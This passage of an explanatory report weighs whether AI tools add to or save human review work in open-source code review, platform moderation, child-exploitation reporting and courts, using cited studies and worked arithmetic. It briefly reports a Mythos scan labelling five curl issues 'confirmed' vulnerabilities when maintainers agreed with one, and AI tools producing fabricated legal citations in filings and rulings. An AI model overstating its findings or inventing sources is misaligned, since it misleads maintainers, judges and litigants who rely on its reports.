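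Extra requests can therefore easily cancel a small saving on each review. Suppose early corrections save the maintainer four minutes on a 30-minute review, but reading the AI's comments takes two. Each review now takes 28 minutes, and a 10% rise in requests would still increase the maintainer's total time by about 3%.

Splitting a change into smaller requests can also increase total review time. Suppose every request takes eight minutes to open, understand and decide on, plus ten minutes for each 100 lines of code. A 200-line change then takes 28 minutes to review. If the author splits it into two 100-line requests, each takes 18 minutes, for a total of 36. The author may prefer this because an AI reviewer gives immediate feedback on each piece. Splitting can still be worthwhile because large changes are hard for people to follow.

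An AI reviewer can also make a pull request larger. Xu and colleagues describe a pull request that grew to cover several unrelated changes during its author's long exchange with Copilot Reviewer. The maintainer then had to ask the author to break it up.

When maintainers have little time to spare, a small rise in requests can make each one wait much longer, as in the queue formula. A tool that speeds up merging at one project may therefore not do so at a busier one.

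### What people do when agents inspect the code

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied how people and AI reviewers divide the work. They analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects that had moved through three stages. At first, only people and older automated tools reviewed code. The projects then added reviewers based on large language models, which comment on a change, and later AI agents, which can also look up the rest of the project and run tests.

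The earlier kind of AI reviewer seems to have added to the discussion. When people began a review and a language model joined in, the median number of human comments was four, compared with two when people reviewed alone. The code changes in the reviews the AI joined may have been harder, which would explain part of the difference, but the AI's comment did not settle most of these reviews.

Agents took over more of the reading in reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents. They inspected the code and posted a summary in 75 to 95% of these cases, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. Agents can evidently reduce the effort people put into a review, but a one-line reply doesn't show whether the agent's inspection was good enough to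 rely on.

Zhong and colleagues measured speed as days from opening to decision per thousand lines of code. The table compares the stage before AI reviewers with the agent stage.

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Before AI reviewers | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 days | 6.0 days |
| Quickly, starting with language models | 22% | 5.4 days | 5.3 days |
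| Quickly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |

The improvements in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but dividing by lines of code may exaggerate them. A request that waits one day scores ten days per thousand lines if it is 100 lines long, but only five if it is 200. If AI makes people submit longer changes, the score improves even when nobody gets a faster decision. This could account for some of the gain, because reviews with agents were consistently associated with larger changes in both groups that improved, though not in the third.

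Review quality did not improve by the study's measure, but that measure is hard to interpret. The researchers counted warning signs, such as very large changes, missing descriptions and long delays. Reviews involving AI usually had more of these signs than reviews by people alone. Most of the difference came from one sign, that the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's requests. A project that runs one AI reviewer on every request will show this sign almost automatically. The researchers did not count the bugs that reached users, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers caught more or fewer bugs than people would have.

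### What companies report about their own tools

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers said that developers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Anthropic built a system in which several agents review each pull request, though people still approve every change. It now runs the system on nearly all of its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

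The system reported problems in 84% of large pull requests, with an average of 7.5 each, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

The dollar cost doesn't include the time people spend on the findings. For every 100 pull requests, 38 more now get comments that someone must consider. If each finding takes four minutes to check and fix, 7.5 findings take half an hour. Most of that work probably falls on the pull request's author, so the tool could reduce reviewers' work while adding to authors'. The extra work may be worthwhile if the findings are real bugs, which usually take more work to fix later.

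These figures are weak evidence that the tool saves time overall. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and because it sells the system, it has a commercial interest in describing review as a bottleneck. The company's models and its engineers' habits were changing quickly, and without a comparison group, the tool's effect can't be separated from those changes. A comment count doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing or how many bugs they missed. The 1% figure includes only findings that engineers marked as wrong, so it leaves out wrong comments that they ignored.

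Usage data from other vendors have similar problems. A review tool can automatically record comments and merge times, but not the time someone spent working out whether a comment was right. Customers who find a tool unhelpful may stop using it and disappear from the data, which makes the remaining results look better.

Companies' spending on review tools is better evidence that code review has become a problem than that AI reviewers have solved it. In 2026 Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that growing review load was a leading concern among engineering managers. Uber, Cloudflare, HubSpot and others have built their own review tools. Uber's tool estimates how risky each change is so that engineers can review the risky ones more closely. Orosz describes the solutions so far as experiments, and engineers who still review carefully have told him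 they feel overloaded.

Curl's maintainers, who don't sell a review tool, also find AI reviewers useful. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that Copilot and Augment Code regularly catch mistakes in pull requests, and that the project would merge worse code without them. The maintainers use these tools in addition to human review, so the benefit is better code, and any time saved would come later from having fewer bugs to fix.

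### Do stronger models reduce the load?

Better models lead people to produce more code, though that code should need fewer corrections. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release made more commits, and that this increase held steady for months, then grew sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Orosz dates the complaints about review to January 2026, when newer models had begun to write more and better code at most companies.

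At curl, as described earlier, better security reports brought more work, and by May 2026 reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Suppose a report that is not a vulnerability takes one hour to deal with, and one that is takes five hours to fix and announce. In 2025, 100 reports with 5 real vulnerabilities would have taken 120 hours. In the same period of 2026, 200 reports with 30 real ones would take 320 hours. The hours per report are invented, but the maintainers' work would grow under any realistic figures because there were more reports of both kinds.

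Reports that are not vulnerabilities can also create useful work. According to Stenberg, about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which someone also has to fix. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, he wrote that the project had received seven security reports in one week that month and confirmed one. Several of the others concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

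Even a very strong model may misjudge what counts as a vulnerability. In May 2026, curl's maintainers received a scan of its code by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers agreed with one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not label as vulnerabilities, almost all of them real.

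The number of real vulnerabilities has kept growing. In late May the maintainers had 12 waiting for the next release, a project record. Stenberg reports that in early October they had 22, including the first of high severity since 2023. Some of these may have built up during July, when the project accepted no reports.

The evidence on AI reviewers is less clear. Agents seem to save people more reading than earlier language-model reviewers did, and later models may save them more. The data from Zhong and colleagues and from the Copilot Reviewer study end in February 2026, so they don't cover models released since. A stronger model reduces the total load only if it cuts the time people spend reviewing each line by a larger factor than it increases the amount of code. At Anthropic, where output per engineer tripled in a year, people would have had to review each line in a third of the time to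 keep the load from growing.

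## Content moderation queues

Social media platforms receive far too many posts for people to review each one, so software makes most of the decisions. The software is usually a classifier, a model that scores each post for how likely it is to break the platform's rules. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below a lower one, and puts the rest in a queue for a moderator.

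Moderators also have queues for posts that the classifier let through but users reported, and for appeals from people whose posts the platform removed. Some countries require platforms to report certain material, such as child sexual abuse images, to an outside body, which then has its own queue.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, break the rules. A classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, which produces 9,000 correct flags and 99,900 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each flag, the queue takes about 907 hours a day, or 113 moderators working eight hours without a break. Because most of the posts they review are harmless, alert fatigue is a risk, as it is in hospitals.

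For a platform that used to review only the posts users reported, the queue of AI-flagged posts is extra work. It saves work only compared with having people read all 10 million posts, which would take more than 83,000 hours a day.

### Moving the thresholds

A platform can shorten the queue by removing more posts automatically. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring flags consist of 8,000 posts that break the rules and 2,000 harmless ones. At 30 seconds per review, removing them all without review saves moderators 83 hours. If half the people who posted the harmless ones appeal, and each appeal takes three minutes, moderators spend 50 hours on 1,000 extra appeals, which reduces the saving to 33 hours.

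Suppose only 500 of the next 10,000 flags are correct. Automatically removing all 10,000 flagged posts saves another 83 hours of first review but adds 4,750 appeals, which take about 238 hours. Moderators therefore have more work overall, even though the first-review queue is shorter.

The break-even point depends on three quantities:

highest share of wrong removals = first-review time / (appeal rate × appeal time)

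Here it is 30 / (0.5 × 180), or one third. Automatic removal saves staff time as long as fewer than a third of the removals are wrong. (This assumes that moderators would have judged every post correctly, and that people who did break the rules appeal equally often either way.)

The formula also shows why staff time is a poor basis for setting the threshold. If only one wronged user in ten appeals, the break-even share is above 100%, so the platform would save staff time even if every removal were a mistake that harmed a user.

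Raising the lower threshold also shortens the queue. If the classifier flagged 80% of bad posts and 0.5% of harmless ones, moderators would have 57,950 flags to review, which would take 483 hours, but 1,000 more bad posts would stay up each day. If each of those posts drew ten user reports and moderators handled every report separately, that would add 83 hours. Grouping the reports by post would cut the added time to about eight hours.

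### What platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation. The European Commission explains that these include the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The Act also gives users a right to appeal, and platforms may not decide those appeals by automated means alone.

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the number of reversals at almost 50 million. If staff spent three minutes on each appeal, the work would take more than four million hours a year, or about 2,400 full-time jobs. The true figure could be much lower if staff only glance at most appeals.

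People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so a 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of moderation decisions are wrong. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That figure is even harder to interpret because an overturned decision isn't always a mistaken one. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, may rule for the user by default if it hasn't received the disputed content within 30 days, according to its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026).

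According to Drecksler (2026), TikTok reported removing about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, compared with 6,354 in October 2024. For the previous six months, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content* reports that a similar share of removals was automated and that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate.

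With those figures, automatic removal almost certainly saves staff time. Reviewing 98 million items at 30 seconds each would take about 816,000 hours. If 2.4% of the removals were wrong and half of those led to a three-minute appeal, the appeals would take about 59,000 hours. The saving is smaller if TikTok would not have assigned people to review most of these items, which is likely for comments.

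TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. These figures are hard to compare with the later ones, which appear to show removals quadrupling and errors tripling. The later total included comments for the first time, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Reported accuracy also depends on how a company confirms its decisions. If it counts a removal as correct unless someone successfully appeals, it will miss every mistake that users don't appeal.

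The evidence that AI has increased total work is weaker for moderators than for people in medicine or software. The published figures count decisions and staff, not time spent. TikTok's smaller workforce suggests, if anything, less human work, though the remaining moderators may be busier. Removals involving a person come to only about 13 per moderator per working day, so moderators presumably spend most of their time on appeals and on posts they leave up, which the removal figures don't include.

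### Should moderators see the AI's prediction?

After automating the cases its classifier is confident about, a platform still has to decide what to show the people who judge the rest. The classifier's score is already available, and showing it seems helpful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking, which resembles moderation in that people make quick yes-or-no judgements on one item after another.

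The participants, American adults recruited online, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could look things up and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true 70% of the time.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when its estimate was 50%. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

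The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on 2,000 new people. The table shows the results, along with the accuracy of the AI working alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Who judges the statements | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
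| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| People, with a rough estimate (one of three values) | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI for confident cases, people for the rest without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI for confident cases, people for the rest with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |

When people judged every statement, showing them the estimate raised their accuracy by more than three percentage points and saved a few seconds, although they were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people the estimate on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People also spent 25% more time under that arrangement, at least partly because they received a wider range of statements.

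A fact-checker learns very little from an AI estimate of 57% and a lot from one of 97%, but people often overrule the latter. Automating those cases prevents this. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the overruling mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

People still improved on the AI's accuracy when they judged the uncertain cases without the estimate. For every 1,000 statements, they spent about four and a half hours and got 14 more answers right than the AI alone, or one more for every 19 minutes of work.

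With better AI, people have to review more statements to gain each extra correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the statements through GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search, and it was right 86.4% of the time. They predict that the best division of work would still send people 13.9% of the statements but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Having people judge every statement while seeing the model's estimate would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The 86.4% figure probably understates the model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

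The results may not carry over fully to moderation. About 65% of the statements were true, whereas posts that break the rules are rare, and the statements were politically neutral. The participants were also amateurs. An earlier study found the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI and judged their own ability about right. Experienced moderators might be more like the radiologists.

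### Reports that investigators cannot use

The clearest case of automation overloading people is outside the platforms. American law requires technology companies that become aware of child sexual exploitation to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports on to the police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

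Almost 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned public web data before using it to train AI models. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that people had since reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376, or 0.4%. It retracted the other 1,093,671. Even the correct reports were of no use to the police when they arrived, because none included a location or a suspect (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026).

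The scanner rarely flagged an item wrongly. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so even if the total was only two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one in 1,800. Nearly all the flags were false because abuse material was so rare. The tool compared files with a database of known abuse images, and a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) said Amazon had also deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" for flagging them.

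That threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data, where a false alarm means losing one harmless image out of billions, but bad for reports that someone else would have to investigate. Amazon used the same flags for both. Its photo-storage service, by contrast, has people verify each match before reporting it, and reported 21,437 images in 2025.

Nobody has published how many hours NCMEC or the police spent on the false reports. It may be fewer than the number of reports suggests, since staff can quickly set aside a report with no suspect and no location. At 30 seconds a file, Amazon's review would have taken about 9,000 hours. Checking the files before reporting them would have taken the company the same time and spared everyone else the false alarms.

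Other companies sent reports that may well have been correct but lacked the details needed to act on them, a problem that precision doesn't measure. NCMEC originally judged more than 90% of the 135,000 reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, unusable because they contained too little information about the user. Only 4% of the dating app Grindr's 111,000 reports gave any location. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and deemed over 80% of those impossible to act on.

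Meta, which sent nearly 11 million reports, uses a classifier to detect children who claim to be adults. Meta (2026) acknowledged that its reports had not adequately explained why it thought a user was a child, so the police could not get a judge's permission to request the account's records. Meta has since added an explanation and at least 30 messages from the conversation to text-based reports. Investigators now have more to read in each of these reports, but also more evidence to show a judge.

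Some of the extra volume had causes other than AI. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking for the first time, and reports in those categories rose by 158% and 323% in 2025. Because of a software error, NCMEC's system also sent investigators low-priority reports that Meta and NCMEC had agreed should not go to them directly. According to Meta, fixing the error reduced the number of reports without abuse images that reached investigators by about 45%. This suggests that routing can matter as much as detection, although Meta was answering criticism from NCMEC at the time and so had a motive to mention the error.

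In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned were sending better reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people confirm detections from the public web before it reports them. The committee credits its inquiry, which opened in April, though NCMEC had already seen significant improvements from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in the early months of the year.

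### Material that people no longer have to see

Automation also spares staff at NCMEC a great deal of distressing work. Companies sent it 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, of which only 21.2 million were unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, software recognises later copies, so staff see fewer duplicates and can concentrate on new material, which may show a child who is still in danger.

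Analysts review a file at least three times before adding its digital fingerprint to a list that companies can use to find copies on their services. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, so a few careful reviews can replace many later ones. Amazon's false alarms show that a list of known images doesn't guarantee correct matches, but NCMEC would have far more to review without matching software.

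Detection also protects users. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before any user reported them, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. Moderators may still have seen many of these pieces, since the figure only measures whether Meta or a user found the material first.

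Matching files against a list of known images does little to catch new ones, which AI makes easy to produce. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports in 2025 about people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. That is still small compared with the millions of copied files, but a new image has no earlier copy on the list, so an analyst has to look at it.

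## Court pilots and AI-written filings

AI affects judges' workload in two ways. Judges can use it to polish a text, find a statute or draft an order. The people who appear before them can use it to write longer filings or to bring cases they would not otherwise have brought. A court chooses its own tools, but it usually has to consider whatever the parties file.

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* reports on interviews with 13 American judges who had adopted AI early. The judges named efficiency as the main benefit, but the interviews also raised the concern that more and longer filings from people without lawyers could overwhelm the courts.

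### The Québec pilot

From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges of the Superior Court of Québec tried out nine AI agents. The court chose the judges partly at random from 42 volunteers, so that the group would resemble the whole bench. One agent revised text and another translated between French and English. Five looked up passages in legal codes or a family law handbook, and the other two corrected citations and helped with computer problems.

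The Superior Court of Québec configured these agents to refuse requests to draft judgments, interpret the law or summarise long texts, and turned off web browsing (*Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). Judges had to verify an agent's output before using it and were not allowed to enter confidential information about ongoing cases.

The judges held 893 sessions with the agents, more than half of them with the writing assistant. That is about three sessions per judge per week, although some judges had access for only part of the period. The table shows how the 19 judges who answered the final survey responded to four of its statements.

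| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents helped me do certain tasks more efficiently | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Their responses are reliable enough for preparatory use | 74% | 16% | 11% |
| I need to do significant verification before using them | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| They sometimes pointed me in a wrong direction | 21% | 37% | 42% |

A judge could reasonably agree with the first three. Most of the judges used the agents to revise text, and someone who wrote a paragraph can quickly see whether a new version still means the same thing. Checking an answer to a legal question requires consulting the law. The court did not time either kind of checking.

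In a separate evaluation, 65% of respondents said their workload had stayed the same, and 14% reported less mental effort on some preparatory tasks. Yet 13 of the 17 judges who answered a survey two months into the pilot reported moderate or significant time savings. The savings may have been too small to notice in a judge's week. If each session saved ten minutes, three sessions would save half an hour.

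Six of the judges lost access before the pilot ended, and only two of them noticed a gap in their work afterwards. This also suggests that the savings were small, though there were only six of these judges and some may not have had time to form a habit.

The court dropped its planned control group because the weekly meetings and individual follow-up for participants already took so much work. Without a control group or measured times, the pilot cannot show whether there was a net saving or a net increase in work.

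### Keeping the agents working

The pilot did create work for the staff who ran the AI tools. Shortly before the planned launch, an update replaced the agents' underlying model with GPT-4.1. The agents' behaviour changed enough that staff had to retest all nine, which delayed the launch by several weeks. Staff later had to fix bugs by reconfiguring and retesting some agents while judges were using them. The court describes the added workload for the coordinating team as significant.

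The court had no AI specialists and needs permission from Québec's justice ministry to hire any. It also had to limit the ministry's help, because a government department that configured the judges' tools could influence what the judges saw.

The court's quality tests used 90 questions and texts, ten for each agent. If staff needed 15 minutes to run and grade each one, a full retest would take 22.5 hours. That is about an hour of staff time per judge in the pilot, but it would fall to about seven minutes if all of the roughly 200 judges on the full bench used the tools. Staff would have to repeat this work after every update, and the court doesn't decide when updates happen.

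The time spent supporting users is harder to spread over more use. If all 22 judges had attended an hour-long meeting in each of the 14 weeks, the meetings would have taken 308 hours of their time, and each of the 893 sessions would have had to save about 21 minutes to make up for it. Later users might need fewer meetings, but the court concluded that it needs its own technical staff and that maintenance will always be necessary.

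The court also recommended offering the agents to every judge who wanted them. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that judges still had no approved institutional tool in September 2026, when Québec's courts issued joint guidelines on AI. The guidelines let judges use AI for tasks such as revising or translating their own writing, but require them to verify the result independently.

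### A randomised trial in Pakistan

A much larger trial in Pakistan did have a control group. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups.

| Judges | AI tool | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law |

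The tool, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its answers include footnotes citing the passages it finds, which judges can open to check the answer. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. It covered the risk of invented citations, and judges practised checking the tool's output against its sources.

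Judges who took the targeted course submitted about 212 prompts each to the tool, compared with 25 for those who took the general course. They also used it differently, with more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal questions. Open-ended questions are the most likely to produce invented law, and their answers take more work to verify. The training may therefore have reduced the checking needed per prompt, though the researchers measured only judges' overall hours. Even so, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked the tool to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasons for one without much input.

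#### More cases in the same hours

Pakistan publishes court records by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who received the tool and the targeted course in the first wave, in March 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, they estimated that the rollout led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

An effect this large is hard to believe. If all the extra cases came from a fifth of the judges, each of them resolved about 32% more than before. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, so a 32% increase would be more than 400 extra cases a year. But judges who took the targeted course had submitted only a little over 200 prompts each after 40 weeks, or roughly two extra cases per prompt. A judge can reuse one good template many times, and some may have used other AI tools, but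 the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate.

The case figures also can't be used to separate the effects of the tool and the training, because the court records end in December 2024 and the control group and the group with general training did not start their courses until February 2025. The evidence that training matters comes instead from how judges used the tool.

In a survey about three months after the training, judges with the tool reported roughly the same hours as the control group, about 16 a week on legal research and 11 on administration. They also rated their workload about the same. If the increase in cases is real, the tool reduced the time per case but not weekly hours. This makes sense in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and 2.26 million pending cases, where judges who finish a case early have others waiting.

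The extra cases do not seem to have come from careless work. The rate of appeals fell by less than 1%, which could be chance. These appeals were within the trial courts, though, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and 42% for the control group. Because an AI grader might be biased toward AI-polished prose, two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample without knowing which opinion came later. The model's ratings matched their combined verdict 71% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

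### The Los Angeles pilot

American judges who use AI also say it saves time, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says AI instantly produces a case chronology that would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour. That comparison leaves out the time spent checking the chronology. In a survey of 112 federal judges that Rodriguez co-authored, more than 60% had used AI in their judicial work at least once, and about 22% used it daily or weekly.

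The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began a year-long pilot in February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that researches the law, summarises motions and helps draft tentative rulings. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the contract is worth roughly $314,000. The contract allows tests in criminal, family and probate cases, but the court has so far limited the tool to certain civil motions.

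According to a court spokesperson, the judges are testing the tool on motions they have already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. Using old motions lets the court compare the tool's work with a real ruling without putting anyone's case at risk. For now, though, the pilot only adds work, because the judges have already done the job the tool is meant to shorten. The court said it would evaluate the tool every quarter and that it was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into use. It has not published any measured time savings.

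### Longer filings that take more checking

While courts test their own AI tools, judges are already reading filings that litigants write with AI. In *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts* (Mach, 2026), Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the court that ran the Québec pilot, said that filings from people without lawyers had become clearer and better organised. Steven Hinkley, a judge in Alberta, said these filings now look the way they should, which they often didn't before.

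Both judges considered this a real benefit, but they had not seen the arguments improve to match. Hinkley also finds it harder to talk people out of bad arguments, perhaps because a chatbot has told them the arguments are sound. Tidy formatting makes filings harder to sort, too, because a weak case no longer looks weak at first glance.

Filings have also become longer and contain more invented or irrelevant citations. Hinkley used to read a brief, follow the argument and see whether it relied on familiar cases. Hinkley said reading these filings is now two jobs instead of one, because a judge must also check whether the cited cases exist, whether they say what the brief claims, and whether the person citing them has understood them.

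Paquette sees the extra length most clearly in applications from people the court has declared vexatious, usually for repeatedly filing meritless lawsuits. They need the chief justice's permission to start a new case, and over the past year their applications have become noticeably longer and more sophisticated. Québec's agents would have been little help with these, since the court had configured them not to summarise long texts.

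Paquette called these observations "necessarily impressionistic" because courts can't confirm which filings people wrote with AI. Some courts require litigants to disclose AI use, but many litigants ignore the rule or don't realise that the tool they used was AI.

### How much filings have grown

The best counts come from American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. People represented themselves in about 11% of cases for two decades, but in 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The table compares 2025 with average levels before capable AI chatbots. Docket entries are the items on a court's record of a case, such as motions, responses, orders and hearing dates.

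| Measure | Before | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 | +79% |
| Docket entries in a self-represented case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Docket entries in a represented case's first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court than before, because there were more cases and each had more entries.

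Lawyers have contributed at least as much to the overall growth. Of every 100 cases in the earlier period, about 11 were self-represented and generated 186 entries. A 158% rise in those entries adds 294. The other 89, which had lawyers, each gained about 4.3 entries, adding 383. The number of represented cases stayed roughly level, so they account for more than half of the extra entries. Lawyers use AI too, and some of their entries may be replies to self-represented opponents.

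Docket entries are a poor measure of work, since one entry can be a routine scheduling notice or a long motion that takes a judge all day. Cases are not taking longer to resolve. Courts now resolve more than 4,000 of the self-represented cases filed each quarter within 180 days, about twice as many as before, and the number of judges has barely changed. Judges must therefore be spending more time on these cases in total or less time on each one, but the records don't show which.

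#### Is AI the cause?

Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured AI's effect. But the pattern is consistent with AI contributing to the rise. The increase is concentrated in types of case that mostly require a well-organised account of the facts, such as civil rights complaints, and is almost absent in patent and securities cases. It also appears in nearly every state. In random samples of 200 complaints a year, a detector found AI-written text in 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, but that study also counts federal civil filings, so the agreement is little evidence about the cause.

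The link to AI is unusually direct in Vermont. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes online guides for immigrants whose green card or citizenship applications have stalled. The guides recommend using Microsoft's Copilot to draft a petition asking a judge to order the immigration agency to act, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and filing in Vermont because the court there is considered fast.

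Those petitioners may well have good cases. Nationally, the outcomes of self-represented cases have hardly changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of the quickly resolved ones before and 63% afterwards, settlements rose slightly, and outright wins stayed below 1%. The courts, like curl's maintainers, therefore have more work even though the average submission is apparently no worse. However, MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions other data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. If so, each one might take less of their time.

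State courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, but there is less evidence about AI's effect on them. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Filings were still recovering from a pandemic slump, and contract disputes drove the increase, so AI may have had little to do with it.

A Stanford study found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. This doesn't show that AI increased the number of lawsuits, because people who used it to draft their complaints might have sued without it.

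### The cost of fabricated citations

*U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by April 2026, researchers and courts had documented at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers filing briefs with fabricated citations. The true number is higher, since the count includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed.

Most of the work is checking citations that turn out to be real. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and confirming that a case exists takes one minute, while reading enough of it to see whether it supports the argument takes ten. For the whole brief, the first check takes 20 minutes and the second more than three hours. If one brief in 50 contains an invented case, court staff who only confirm that cases exist will spend about 17 hours for each such brief they find. The opposing lawyers may do the same checks at their client's expense.

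Finding a fabrication creates more work. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents with AI errors in four criminal cases, and that an appeal court decided to appoint a judge to investigate how it happened.

Courts can order the person responsible for a bad filing to pay a fine or lawyers' fees. A Los Angeles lawyer was fined $10,000 in 2025 for citing cases that did not exist. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a man who sued two organisations that manage internet domain names. He filed duplicate motions and kept citing fake cases even after apologising for earlier AI errors, and he is now appealing against an order to pay $66,000 in lawyers' fees. At $600 an hour, that would cover 110 hours of a lawyer's time, though probably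 not all of it was spent on the citations. Fines and fee awards do not restore the time that court staff spent on these filings.

In 2025 two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, also issued rulings with nonexistent cases and false quotations, which they blamed on a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Wu reports that lawyers in the two cases found the mistakes. The AI may have saved time in the judges' chambers, but the lawyers checked the rulings and the judges then had to correct them.

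## What overload does to the quality of review

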